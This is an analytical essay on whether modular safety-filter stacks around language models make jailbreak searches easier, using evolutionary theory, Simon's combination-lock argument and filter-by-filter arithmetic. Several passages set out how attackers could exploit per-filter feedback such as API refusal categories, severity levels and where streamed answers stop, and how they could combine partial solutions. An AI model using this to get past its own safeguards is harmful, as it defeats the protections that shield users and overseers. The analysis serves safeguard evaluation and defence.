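# Do modular AI safety filters speed up attackers' adaptation? The comparison with modularity in evolution

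## Safety filters, attackers and fitness landscapes

Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, combine several safeguards to keep people from getting harmful help from them. They train the model to decline harmful requests. They also place safety filters around the model, components that can block a request before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. Attackers look for jailbreaks, requests that get past these safeguards.

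An attacker who fails can try again with something slightly different and keep whatever seems to have helped. Natural selection works in a similar way, and evolutionary biologists have long studied what makes it fast or slow. In some models, organisms adapt faster when the problem they face is modular, meaning that it splits into parts they can improve one at a time. The usual defence of a language model also consists of parts, which developers often build and test separately. This raises the question of whether attackers get through such a defence sooner than they would get through one that worked as a single whole.

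### One request through a filter stack

In the simplest arrangement, a request faces three obstacles. The first is an input filter, usually a classifier (a program that sorts content into categories). Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, describes the kind of model used for this, a guardrail model, as a classifier whose one job is to read a piece of content and decide whether it is safe. If the input filter lets the request through, the main model reads it and may decline in its own words. This trained tendency to decline is the second obstacle, the refusal layer. If the model answers, the third obstacle, an output filter, checks the answer before the user sees it.

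*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) shows how the thresholds work in a small experiment. The filter estimated the probability that each prompt was harmful. In one condition, it blocked any prompt that scored 0.5 or more. In another, it passed prompts below 0.3 straight to the model and blocked those at 0.9 or above. For prompts in between, the model wrote an answer, and the same filter released it only if the answer scored below 0.5. Each of the 970 test prompts had one of four outcomes: the model answered, the model refused, the filter blocked the prompt, or the filter blocked the answer.

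Only the first of those outcomes counts for an attacker. A filter stack is a set of several safety filters and the refusal layer, used together so that an attack has to pass all of them.

Refusals can also look different to the user depending on which part of the system produced them. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, separates system-level refusals, where the user gets an error message or nothing at all, from model-level refusals, where the model declines in words. A user who can tell the two apart knows roughly which part of the system blocked the request. This is a weak form of per-filter feedback, which is information about which filters an attack passed and which stopped it. OpenAI gave outside testers a much stronger form before it released its GPT-5.6 models in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the testers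 saw the classifiers' labels in real time, which real attackers cannot do.

The parts of commercial stacks depend on each other more than those in the three-part sketch. In GPT-5.6, a fast classifier first decides only whether a conversation touches on biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model, the safety reasoner, classifies the answer using a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. The two larger GPT-5.6 models also have activation classifiers, which monitor the numbers that the network computes internally while it writes. When these classifiers predict harmful content, the system pauses the text on the user's screen until a separate check confirms or rejects the prediction.

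Anthropic does something similar for cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5.1, a model it released in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a probe on the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes whatever it flags to a separate classifier. The probe's and classifier's verdicts together determine whether a request is blocked. On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

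In a screen of this kind, the second stage checks only what the first has flagged, so an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second. The two stages therefore count as one filter, and the number of classifiers in a system card is a poor guide to how many separate things an attacker has to get right.

### Why developers keep the parts separate

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company trains the model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". The hope is that parts trained on different material will make different mistakes, but separate training does not guarantee this.

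Keeping filters outside the model also has practical advantages. It lets Anthropic offer the same model with different levels of filtering. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the numbers that training sets), but the public gets Fable with strict filters, while vetted organisations get Mythos with some of those filters relaxed. The refusal layer can have some flexibility too. OpenAI can switch Astra to a more cautious refusal boundary for risky accounts, but it had to train the model to have this second boundary. Separate filters can also be reused with later models. GPT-5.6, for example, uses an updated version of the topic classifiers from earlier releases. Activation classifiers are an exception. OpenAI has to train a new set for each model because patterns of internal activity differ between models.

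Separate parts are also easier to measure. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests of Astra on the main model without the production filters, and notes that they cover only one layer of the stack. For the monitoring system around GPT-5.6, it published recall, the share of harmful items that the system catches, on a deliberately hard test set. In biology, recall was 87.7 percent for prompts, 89.7 percent for the model's answers and 94.8 percent overall. In cybersecurity, it was 74.9, 79.8 and 80.6 percent. Testing each part separately is common practice but not a requirement. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, accepts attack exercises against all safeguards combined or against individual components.

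Developers have also begun to merge some of the parts. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* used one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) introduced exchange classifiers, which assess an answer together with the conversation that led to it.

### The evolutionary terms

A fitness landscape gives every possible variant of an organism a score for success. We can picture a population climbing this landscape by repeatedly moving to a neighbouring variant with a higher score. Climbing works when small changes usually have small effects and better variants lie close to good ones. It fails when every change makes the new score unrelated to the old one. A landscape for attacks works the same way, with each possible attack scored by how far it gets.

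*Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability* (Wagner and Altenberg, 1996) compares two attempts to evolve computer programs through variation and selection. In 1959, Friedberg randomly changed programs' code and kept the better versions, but the changes effectively randomised what the programs did, and nothing improved. Koza, in work published in 1992, swapped whole branches of the programs' structure and evolved programs that performed well on complex tasks. The results differed because of how changes to the code translated into changes in performance.

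Four more terms describe that translation:

- A **module** is a part whose elements interact strongly with one another and weakly with everything else. When experimenters switched on the fruit fly's "eyeless" gene in the wrong places, complete eyes grew on wings, legs and antennae, with all their internal parts in order.
- **Pleiotropy** means that one change affects several traits. A single variant of a human haemoglobin gene protects carriers against malaria and causes sickle-cell disease in people who inherit two copies.
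- **Epistasis** means that the effect of one change depends on others. In Labrador retrievers, one gene decides between black and brown fur, but it makes no difference to the coat of a dog whose version of a second gene keeps dark pigment out of the fur altogether.
- **Recombination** joins parts from different individuals. A bacterium that already resists one antibiotic can pick up a gene from a neighbour and resist a second.

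Wagner and Altenberg define modularity through pleiotropy. In their illustration, three genes act mainly on one group of traits that serves one function, three others act mainly on a second group, and few effects cross between the groups. They expect this arrangement to speed up adaptation because improving one function then does little damage to another that selection has already improved. Their paper is a review and a research programme. The models and influenza data that tested this expectation came later.

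### What corresponds to what

| In evolution | In an attack on a filter stack | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Organism | An attack | Attackers can abandon a line of attack and start afresh |
| Mutation | An edit to the attack | Mutations are blind, while attackers edit with a purpose |
| Selection | The attacker keeps what works | The attacker needs some sign of partial progress |
| Gene exchange | Attackers share and combine partial solutions | The pieces have to go on working once joined |
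| Pleiotropy | One edit affects several filters | Filters change when developers update them |

For organisms, the speed of adaptation is the gain in fitness per unit of time, while for attackers it is measured by the number of attempts, or hours, before an attack works. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026), a survey of evolutionary algorithms as tools for attacking and defending AI systems, distinguishes similarly between fixed-budget analysis, which compares how far searches get with the same resources, and fixed-target analysis, which measures the resources needed to reach a set goal. A search can do well by one measure and badly by the other, for example if it improves quickly and then stalls just short of the goal. An organism that stalls there has still gained fitness, whereas an attacker who gets past all but one of the filters still has no answer.

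That survey is the closest work to this question, but it covers evolution as a search tool rather than the use of biological findings to predict how attackers will fare. No published work seems to apply the findings on modularity to safety filters. The link is an inference from two separate literatures, not a claim the biologists make.

### A modular defence and a modular attack

The inference has a gap because Wagner and Altenberg describe modularity in the organism that adapts, whereas in this comparison the attack adapts and the modularity in question is in the defence.

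A little notation makes the gap visible. Let *x* be an attack, and let *p*₁(*x*) equal 1 if the first part of the stack lets it through and 0 if not, with *p*₂(*x*) and so on for the other parts. The attack succeeds if the product

*p*₁(*x*) × *p*₂(*x*) × … × *p*ₖ(*x*)

equals 1. The defence is modular if developers can train or replace each *p* without touching the rest. But every *p* in that product still depends on the whole of *x*. The attack is modular only if *x* itself divides into pieces *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₖ, each of which matters to one part of the stack and hardly at all to the others, so that the product becomes

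*p*₁(*x*₁) × *p*₂(*x*₂) × … × *p*ₖ(*x*ₖ).

In that case an attacker can get the first piece of the attack right, then work on the second without changing the first, provided that some feedback shows when each piece is right. A modular defence creates this situation only if the attack divides into pieces that match the defence's modules.

Suppose that two filters each block anything scoring 0.5 or more, and that an attack scores 0.7 on the first and 0.6 on the second. If an edit lowers the first score to 0.4 and leaves the second at 0.6, the attacker only has the second filter left to get past. But the same edit might raise the second score to 0.8, which would leave the attack further from passing that filter than before. This could happen even if different teams built the two filters from different data. An edit could also lower both scores below 0.5, in which case the attacker succeeds quickly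 because the filters share a weakness, not because they are modular.

Real stacks probably have a good deal of pleiotropy. The input filter and the refusal layer read the same request, the output filter reads an answer that depends on that request, and an activation classifier monitors the computation that produces the answer. A change aimed at one part will therefore often affect the others. How often this happens, and whether it helps or hurts the attacker, has to be measured because it can't be inferred from the layout of the stack.

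Merging the filters into a single classifier may not stop an attacker from solving the problem in parts, because the classifier could still respond to several features of an attack more or less independently.

A defence made of separate parts may be easier to beat, because an attacker can solve one part and keep that solution while working on the next. Herbert Simon's imaginary safe illustrates this: each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, so a thief can solve the dials one at a time. Added filters may instead slow attackers down, which is the reasoning behind defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies the same reasoning through the Swiss cheese model from accident research, in which harm gets through a stack of slices only if the holes line up. A third possibility is that the comparison with evolution fails, because defenders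 can redesign their defences on purpose, unlike most of what organisms adapt to. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), for example, describes how OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections.

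## Why a defence made of separate parts may be easier to search

The best-known argument that separable problems are easy to solve comes from the economist and early AI researcher Herbert Simon. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) argues that many complex systems, from living cells to business firms, consist of parts within parts because such systems form far faster than systems of the same size without stable parts. Simon illustrated this with two watchmakers, then used the safe with the clicking dials to extend the argument from evolution to problem solving.

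### The safe and the watchmakers

The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so there are 100¹⁰ possible combinations. Someone guessing blindly will try about half of them, or fifty billion billion, before it opens. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, each dial takes about 50 tries and all ten take about 500.

Simon credited the example to D. P. Simon and noted that the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had already named the principle "selection by components". Ashby (1956) used a larger case, with a thousand components that can each take a hundred values. At one test per second, a searcher who can settle each component separately finishes in a little over a day. If the searcher has to test whole combinations, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, and even a machine that tests a million every microsecond makes practically no difference. Automation alone would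 therefore not be enough for an attacker who gets no sign of partial success.

The watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, both build watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them by phone. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of about ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of those into a watch, so he loses only a few parts' work when interrupted. By Simon's rough calculation, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch if the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100 for each part added.

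Simon cautioned in a footnote that the safe example may overstate how much time evolution saves, because it treats every combination as equally likely. He thought the watchmaker example greatly understates the saving, because the watchmakers' parts always come together in the right order. He still held to the general claim forty years later, arguing in *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution* (Simon, 2002) that modular organisms gain fitness much faster than others.

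Attackers rarely start from random text, because they can begin with something that worked on an earlier model. Simon counted such previous experience as a separate source of selectivity, alongside feedback from the current search. Blind search is therefore an unrealistically slow baseline, and clicks probably save attackers less work than the example of the safe suggests.

### Three conditions

The defective safe is easy to open because it meets three conditions:

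1. The parts can be adjusted separately. Turning one dial leaves the others where they are.
2. Feedback arrives for each part. A click tells the searcher about one dial, whereas the door only opens when all ten are right.
3. Progress is kept. A dial that has reached its setting stays there.

If the dials were geared together, setting the second would disturb the first. If they didn't click when set correctly, the searcher couldn't tell nine correct dials from none. If the dials slipped back after a few seconds, the searcher would have to get all ten right almost at once.

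Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, calculated how much time such conditions save. He imagined *N* variables, each with a chance *p* of becoming stable in any given second. If all of them must become stable in the same second, the average wait is 1/*p*ᴺ seconds. If they settle one after another, and each stays stable while the next one settles, the wait is *N*/*p*. If they all settle independently at the same time, it is roughly 1/*p*. Ashby compared this to a crystal, which can grow in a solution because each molecule that joins it stays there. Billions of molecules would never fall into place simultaneously.

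*There's plenty of time for evolution* (Wilf and Ewens, 2010) gives a more exact result for the case where all the parts are searched at once. In its model, a player guesses a word of *L* letters from an alphabet of *K* letters. A player who learns only whether the whole word is right needs *K*ᴸ rounds on average. If the player learns which letters are right and keeps them, the number of rounds grows only as *K* log *L*. For a word of 20,000 letters and an alphabet of 40, this is about 390 rounds. Wilf and Ewens were answering the objection that evolution has not had enough time to produce complex organisms. They thought this objection ignored the way selection retains improvements.

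However, the model assumes all three conditions, so it shows how much they help a searcher but not whether a particular problem meets them.

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, examined what happens when the third condition partly fails, using the model of a lock with lettered wheels that must spell a target phrase. For a 23-letter phrase, blind guessing at one combination per second would take about 10²⁵ years. Keeping each correct letter reduces this to about ten minutes, even if the guesser has to find the letters one at a time.

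Arthur then let the correct wheels slip. Above a slip rate that Arthur calls the error threshold, the searcher loses matches too quickly to build on them, and the search becomes effectively random. The threshold is lower for longer phrases. By Arthur's formula, the threshold is about 1 in 550 per correct letter per turn if the searcher can find the 23 letters in any order and spins every wrong wheel on each turn.

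Unlike someone working with this lock, an attacker can save copies. If an edit ruins something that worked, the attacker can go back to the previous version and has wasted only one attempt, as long as the filters stay the same.

Commercial services can also give attackers some feedback on separate filters. Anthropic's developer guide, *Handle streaming refusals*, describes how its API marks a response that a classifier has stopped and gives a category and an explanation. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models can return a risk category, a severity level from safe to high, and whether the filter blocked the content. Developers need this information to handle blocked requests, but an attacker with an account could use it too.

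A severity level can be more useful to an attacker than a click on a combination lock. A click only shows that a dial is right, while a drop from high to medium severity suggests that an edit is moving the attack in the right direction. A category label may be less useful, since several filters can cover the same category. An attacker can also learn from where a response stops, because if it breaks off halfway, the request must have passed any filter that could have blocked it before the model began to write.

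### Three filters in numbers

An invented example shows how much the three conditions matter for a filter stack. Its numbers don't describe any real filter.

Suppose a stack has three filters, 1 in 1,000 variants of an attack passes each of them, and passing one filter makes a variant no more likely to pass another. If the attacker only learns whether the whole attack worked, the search takes about 1,000³ tries, or a billion. If all three conditions for searching each filter separately hold, the attacker needs about 1,000 tries per filter, or 3,000 in total. The first search would take fewer than a billion tries if the filters tended to miss the same variants.

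The figure of 3,000 tries applies if the attacker deals with the filters one after another, as in Ashby's *N*/*p* case. If every filter gave a verdict on every try, the attacker could work on all three pieces at once, and Wilf and Ewens's formula would give about 1,830 tries. The first assumption is usually more realistic, because when an input filter blocks a request, the model produces no answer and the attacker learns nothing about the output filter.

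The first condition is the doubtful one, because an edit made to pass one filter may affect the others. Suppose an edit made for a later filter has a chance *q* of undoing the pass at each earlier filter, independently for each one. The attacker saves every version that gets further than the last saved one, and returns to the latest saved version when an edit fails.

The first filter takes 1,000 tries, as before. At the second, an edit is useful only if it passes the second filter and also leaves the pass at the first intact. The chance of both is (1−*q*)/1,000, so this stage takes 1,000/(1−*q*) tries. At the third filter, two earlier passes have to survive, which takes 1,000/(1−*q*)² tries. The expected total is

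1,000 × (1 + 1/(1−*q*) + 1/(1−*q*)²).

| *q* | Tries for filter 1 | Tries for filter 2 | Tries for filter 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 111,000 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 million | about 10 million |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion | about 1 billion |

At *q* = 0.999, an edit preserves an earlier pass only once in 1,000 times, which is as often as a completely new variant would pass that filter. The attacker's earlier work therefore gives no advantage, and the total is back at about a billion. A defence can therefore be more or less separable.

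The number of tries rises slowly at first, though, and steeply only once most edits undo an earlier pass. When half of them do, the attacker needs little more than twice as many tries as when none do. The filters nearly work as a single whole only when almost all edits undo earlier passes. Some overlap between filters, such as from reading the same request, is not enough to make the defence hard to search in parts.

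With only two filters and *q* = 0.5, an attacker who can return to saved copies needs about 3,000 tries. An attacker who had to start again from nothing whenever an edit undid the first pass would need about a million, as many as with no feedback on the separate filters.

By the same formula, adding a fourth filter of the same strength raises the total in the example from 7,000 to 15,000 tries at *q* = 0.5, and from 111,000 to about 1.1 million at *q* = 0.9. Developers who multiply the pass rates of filters they tested separately would instead conclude that the fourth filter makes the attack 1,000 times harder. The argument suggests that a stack of separate filters may be much weaker than the product of their pass rates implies, and weaker than a single integrated filter that actually lets through only one variant in a billion. It gives no reason to remove filters, because even at *q* = 0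 the attacker needs another 1,000 tries to get past the fourth.

The order in which the attacker meets the filters also matters, because *q* counts only damage to filters that the attacker has already passed. An edit for the first filter can change the score on the second without undoing any progress, since the attacker hasn't started on the second yet. Ashby called a system "reducible" when one part affects another but the second does not affect the first, and he expected such systems to allow some search by components. An attacker would want to begin with the part that later edits disturb least, but this may not be possible because the input filter comes first.

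Some choices affect every filter at once, such as the language or general format of a request. This need not stop an attacker from working in parts. Frenken and Mendritzki (2011), in *Optimal modularity*, compared three systems built around nine elements with two settings each:

- If every element affects every other, finding the best design means testing all 2⁹ = 512 combinations.
- If the elements form three separate groups of three, the search takes 2³ = 8 periods, because it can proceed in all the groups at once.
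- If three extra elements connect the groups, the searcher fixes these shared elements, optimises each group, and then repeats the process for every other setting of the shared elements. That takes 8 × 8 = 64 periods.

An attacker could similarly choose a format, adjust the details for each filter, and try another format if that fails. The shared choice makes the search longer than it would be with fully separate parts, but still much shorter than trying every combination. Too many shared choices remove this advantage. When Frenken and Mendritzki split the nine elements into nine groups and added nine connecting elements, the search took 1,024 periods, twice as long as with no groups.

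Searching in parts can also miss the best solution. Lorenz, Jeng and Deem (2012), in *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems*, write that modularity helps a biological system "save its work" and lets it recombine existing modules. But they point out that modular solutions are a tiny fraction of all possible ones, and that the best solution is often not modular. An attacker who only works filter by filter could likewise miss an attack that succeeds only as a whole.

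### A PIN checked in two halves

The same arithmetic applies to a real security flaw in home Wi-Fi routers. Wi-Fi Protected Setup is a standard for making secure home networks easier to set up, and one of its methods requires only the router's eight-digit PIN. The last digit is a checksum, which anyone can calculate from the other seven, so there are 10⁷ possible PINs. But CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011), an official warning, explains that the router's reply to a wrong PIN reveals whether the first half is correct.

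An attacker can therefore find the first four digits in at most 10,000 attempts and the remaining three in at most 1,000, so checking the PIN in halves reduces the maximum number of attempts from ten million to 11,000. All three conditions hold because the attacker can change the second half without changing the first, the reply gives feedback on the first half, and the PIN stays the same between attempts.

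This is a precedent only for the arithmetic. The two halves of a PIN do not affect each other (*q* = 0), but the filters around a language model all examine parts of the same exchange.

Many routers also allowed unlimited guesses, according to the CERT Coordination Center. One manufacturer, Technicolor, replied that its routers locked for five minutes after five attempts, and that finding the PIN could take up to about 189 hours, or just under eight days. At that rate, an attacker who had to try all ten million whole PINs would need nearly twenty years.

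## How modularity speeds adaptation in evolutionary models and in influenza

Unlike the two halves of a router's PIN, the parts of an organism usually affect each other, because many of the same genes shape them. A population may therefore be unable to improve one part without making another worse. For this reason, Wagner and Altenberg expected adaptation to be faster when each gene affects fewer parts (limited pleiotropy).

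### Improving one function without damaging another

Suppose an animal's jaw works well but its legs do not. If the same genes shape both, selection removes many mutations that would help the legs, because most changes to a good jaw make it worse.

Wagner and Altenberg found similar reasoning in two fields. The biologist John Bonner had described "gene nets" in 1988 as groups of gene actions that can change without influencing other groups. Computer scientists had proposed a "building block hypothesis" to explain the good performance of genetic algorithms, which search for solutions through variation and selection.

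Wagner and Altenberg were less sure how organisms had become modular, and thought biologists didn't yet know enough to judge the competing explanations. Because people design safety filters, the comparison with them depends on how modularity affects the speed of adaptation rather than how it evolved, and modularity doesn't always speed adaptation up.

Lorenz and colleagues report that on a smooth landscape with a single peak, modularity speeds up adaptation if only one trait is badly adapted, but may slow it down if all traits are equally bad. A likely reason for the slowdown is that a mutation with many effects can improve several bad traits at once. By analogy, limited pleiotropy should help an attacker most when a single new filter has stopped an old jailbreak, but it may not help an attacker whose first attempt fails every filter.

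Lorenz and colleagues concluded that the benefits of modularity may only appear under other assumptions, such as a rugged landscape. A rugged landscape has many fitness peaks, and a population can get stuck on a low one because any one mutation would lower its fitness.

### A population that exchanges modules

Park, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Modularity Enhances the Rate of Evolution in a Rugged Fitness Landscape*, worked out mathematically how modularity affects adaptation on such a landscape. Their model population has *N* individuals. Each has a sequence of *L* loci, or positions, and each locus is in one of two states, +1 or −1. The sequence consists of *K* modules of equal length. Three processes change the population:

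1. **Selection.** Individuals copy themselves at a rate equal to their fitness, and each copy replaces a randomly chosen individual.
2. **Mutation.** Each locus switches to its other state at rate *µ*.
3. **Exchange.** At rate *ν* for each module, an individual loses its own version and receives the corresponding module from a randomly chosen individual. This stands for horizontal gene transfer.

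Fitness depends on pairs of loci:

*f* = 2*L* + Σ *J*ᵢⱼ Δᵢⱼ *s*ᵢ *s*ⱼ

Here *s*ᵢ is the state of locus *i*, and Δᵢⱼ is 1 if loci *i* and *j* interact and 0 if they don't. *J*ᵢⱼ is a random number that determines whether the pair does better with matching or opposite states, and by how much. The constant 2*L* keeps fitness from becoming negative. Physicists call this kind of system a spin glass. The landscape is rugged because the pairs often conflict. For example, if locus A should match both B and C, but B and C should differ, no choice of states suits all three pairs.

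The modularity measure, *M*, describes where the interactions lie. Each locus interacts with partners scattered across the whole sequence at *M* = 0 and only with partners in its own module at *M* = 1. With *K* modules, the share of interactions between modules is (1 − 1/*K*)(1 − *M*). For five modules, this share falls from 80 percent at *M* = 0 to zero at *M* = 1. The average number of interactions per locus in this model is the same at every value of *M*.

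For an attacker, *M* = 1 would mean that the attack itself divides into one piece for each filter, not just that the defence has separate filters.

### Where modularity enters the formula

For a population that starts with random sequences, Park and colleagues derived the average fitness at short times:

*f*(*t*) = 2*L* + *at* + *bt*²

*a* = 2*L*(1 − 1/*N*)

*b* = −(1 − 1/*N*) × {4*L*²/*N* + 4*µL* + 2*νL*[(1 − 1/*K*)(1 − *M*)(1 − 4/*N*) + 1/*N*]}

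The initial speed of adaptation, *a*, does not depend on modularity. The second coefficient, *b*, is negative and measures how quickly adaptation slows. Its three terms come from finite population size, mutation and exchange. *M* appears only in the exchange term, where it is multiplied by *ν*, so modular and non-modular populations gain fitness equally fast when *ν* is zero.

The exchange term also contains the share of interactions that cross between modules. When an individual receives a new module, the interactions inside that module arrive intact. But the module now interacts with a different surrounding sequence, so it may work badly in the recipient even if it worked well in the donor. Exchange therefore does more damage when more interactions cross between modules.

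The table applies the formula to the values Park and colleagues used in their simulation: *L* = 100, *N* = 10,000, *K* = 5, *µ* = 0.05 and *ν* = 0.6, with fitness scaled down by a factor of ten. In the row without exchange, *ν* is zero.

| Population | *b* per locus | Fitness gained per locus by *t* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No exchange, any *M* | −0.0020 | 0.0095 |
| Exchange, *M* = 1 | −0.0020 | 0.0095 |
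| Exchange, *M* = 0 | −0.0116 | 0.0071 |

The simulations agreed well with the formula, giving −0.0019 for the modular population and −0.0113 for the non-modular one. By *t* = 0.5, the modular population had gained about a third more fitness than the non-modular one, but no more than a population without any exchange. At this early stage, modularity helped only by preventing the slowdown that exchange caused in the non-modular population.

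This helps explain why modularity is useless without exchange in this model, while a thief working alone can easily open Simon's defective safe. The safe's clicks give the thief extra information, and its dials don't affect each other. In the model, a mutation changes one locus, which interacts with the same number of others on average whether they are in one module or spread across the sequence. The arrangement matters only when whole modules are exchanged. A lone attacker may still benefit from feedback from each filter, but the model gives no additional reason to expect this.

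### Why the lead ends

The formula describes only the very beginning. Its curve for the non-modular population turns downwards at about *t* = 0.86, so the later course has to come from the simulation. In the simulation, the modular population had a higher average fitness until about *t* = 182, when the non-modular population overtook it.

Park and colleagues explain this as a trade-off in which evolution can be faster within the small subset of modular arrangements, but the best arrangements may lie outside it. In the fully modular simulation, each locus interacted only with the 19 others in its module, while in the non-modular one it interacted with about 19 loci spread over the whole sequence. Park, Niestemski and Deem (2012), in *Quasispecies Theory for Evolution of Modularity*, also expected less modular systems to win in the long run.

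The eventual difference was small. The curves fitted to the simulation level off only about 4 percent lower for the modular population.

Park and colleagues also started a population with identical sequences. The modular population again led, this time until about *t* = 230, but modularity took longer to have an effect. Its effect first appears in the fourth-order term of the formula, where it depends on both *ν* and *µ*². Identical individuals have nothing useful to exchange until mutations have made them different. Attackers who all start from the same published jailbreak would be in a similar position.

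Modularity had a stronger effect on more rugged landscapes. When fitness depended on larger groups of loci instead of pairs, exchange between non-modular sequences did more damage. Modularity also helped more when the environment changed often or drastically.

### When exchange itself helps

Both populations in the main simulation exchanged modules, so comparing them cannot show whether exchange is better than no exchange. Other research has addressed that question.

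*Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) reviews two opposing effects of recombination on rugged landscapes. Early on, recombination can bring together beneficial mutations that arose in different individuals. Without it, the lineages carrying these mutations compete, and one good mutation may be lost when the other spreads. Once the population has reached a peak, recombination tends to trap it there, because a rare individual with part of a better combination will probably recombine with one of the many at the peak, which breaks the combination up.

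Nowak, Neidhart and colleagues (2014), in *Multidimensional Epistasis and the Transitory Advantage of Sex*, simulated both effects. On rugged landscapes that didn't change, any advantage of recombination was temporary, and populations without it always overtook the others eventually. This resembles the crossing at *t* = 182 but has a different cause. The recombining population falls behind because it gets stuck on a local peak, whereas the modular population falls behind because its landscape offers lower fitness in the long run. Attackers who only combine existing pieces could run into either problem.

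Srivastava and colleagues write that recombination can strongly speed up adaptation on a rugged landscape if the landscape is modular and recombination keeps the modules intact. They cite *Genome structure and the benefit of sex* (Watson, Weinreich and Wakeley, 2011), which compared sexual and asexual populations on modular landscapes with many peaks. An asexual population had to cross the valleys between peaks through harmful intermediate steps, unless several specific mutations happened at once. In a sexual population, an individual could skip the valley by receiving a complete module from another individual, even if some of the module's mutations would have been harmful on their own. This only worked when strongly interacting mutations lay close together on the genome, so that they usually stayed together during recombination.

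Experiments with the bacterium *Escherichia coli* confirm that exchanging genes can speed up adaptation. In *Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations*, Cooper (2007) used a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that can transfer genes between bacteria, to allow recombination in some populations. Recombination increased the rate of adaptation about three times more at a high mutation rate, where beneficial mutations competed with each other, than at a low one. In *Sexual recombination and increased mutation rate expedite evolution of Escherichia coli*, Peabody, Li and Kao (2017) studied a strain that could recombine continuously and found genetic traces of a mating that had combined two beneficial mutations in one fitter descendant.

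Neither experiment compared modular with non-modular landscapes, so they support only the part of the argument about exchange. They suggest that sharing helps attackers most when many of them have found different partial solutions at about the same time.

### The influenza estimate

Influenza is closer to an attacker's situation because the virus adapts to a defence with several parts. The human immune system recognises the virus at particular sites on its proteins, called epitopes, and changes at these sites help the virus escape. The viral genome also has eight separate segments. When two different viruses infect the same cell, their offspring can inherit segments from both, a process called reassortment.

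Park and colleagues used their model to estimate how much modularity contributes to the evolution of H3N2, a seasonal influenza virus. They represented the virus's proteins by 100 loci in about five modules. About five amino acids change per year in a region of 100 amino acids containing the epitopes of haemagglutinin, the surface protein that lets the virus enter cells. They chose *µ* = 0.05 and *ν* = 0.6, assuming that mutation and exchange contribute equally to the rate of evolution.

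The fitness data came from Łuksza and Lässig, who had estimated each strain's fitness from changes in its frequency in sequence databases. H3N2 typically stays within a cluster of similar strains for three to five years and then jumps to a new one. Park and colleagues averaged the fitness gains over four such periods and scaled their model to match the average gain at five years. The scale had to be 25 percent larger for the non-modular version than for the modular one (0.125 instead of 0.1). They concluded that a modular landscape could account for about 25 percent of the observed rate of fitness increase.

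This is weak evidence that modularity sped up the virus's evolution, because both versions could match the average gain once they had the right scale. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the virus might have evolved a 25 percent higher replication rate in some other way. They favour modularity because the epitopes, the gene segments and the immune response are all modular. They also point out that a modular theory of immune recognition predicts vaccine effectiveness better than a non-modular one, with an *R*² (the share of variation explained) of 0.81 against 0.59. This supports modular recognition but doesn't show that it makes the virus adapt faster.

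The estimate also depends on the chosen exchange rate, *ν*, which multiplies the early effect of modularity. With the chosen values, exchange would change six times as many loci as mutation in a population of unrelated sequences. Exchange and mutation could contribute equally only if the exchanged modules were already very similar, but the model starts from random sequences.

It is also unclear whether influenza can exchange the relevant modules separately. If they are the epitopes on haemagglutinin, they all lie on the same genome segment, so reassortment moves them together. Exchanging them separately would require recombination within that segment. According to the review *Evolution of Influenza A Virus by Mutation and Re-Assortment*, researchers often consider such recombination absent or very rare, though some studies have reported it.

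If the modules are whole segments, reassortment can exchange them, but virologists disagree about whether this helps the virus. Villa and Lässig (2017), in *Fitness cost of reassortment in human influenza*, identified 103 reassortments between the segments for haemagglutinin and neuraminidase, the virus's other main surface protein, in H3N2 samples from 1968 to 2015. Reassortments between distantly related strains were rarer than they would be without selection against them, and the resulting viruses had fewer descendants than their parent strains. Villa and Lässig inferred that the two proteins work best in particular combinations. In the model's terms, this means that many interactions cross between the segments.

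Müller, Stolz and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian inference of reassortment networks reveals fitness benefits of reassortment*, analyzed complete genomes and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that H3N2 lineages that still had descendants at least two years later had more reassortment than lineages that died out sooner. The disagreement may be partly due to time span, because Villa and Lässig measured the growth of new lineages over about a year, and Müller and colleagues note that fitness effects are harder to see over short periods. Until researchers settle this, the 25 percent figure shows how large the effect could be under one model's assumptions, but is little evidence of its size in real influenza.

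### What this would mean for attackers

Applied to a filter stack, these results predict that modularity gives attackers an early advantage if they share and combine partial solutions. Suppose one attacker finds a wording that passes the input filter, and another finds an answer format that passes the output filter. If each piece affects only its own filter, combining them saves each attacker a search. If the wording also changes the answer, or the format makes the request look suspicious, the combined attack may fail.

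Researchers could test this by combining pairs of attacks that each pass a different filter and counting how often the result passes both. Modular defences should let more of these combinations through than integrated defences of equal strength. A single attacker could also benefit by combining pieces from different attempts. AI agents could do this on a large scale if they had access to each other's results.

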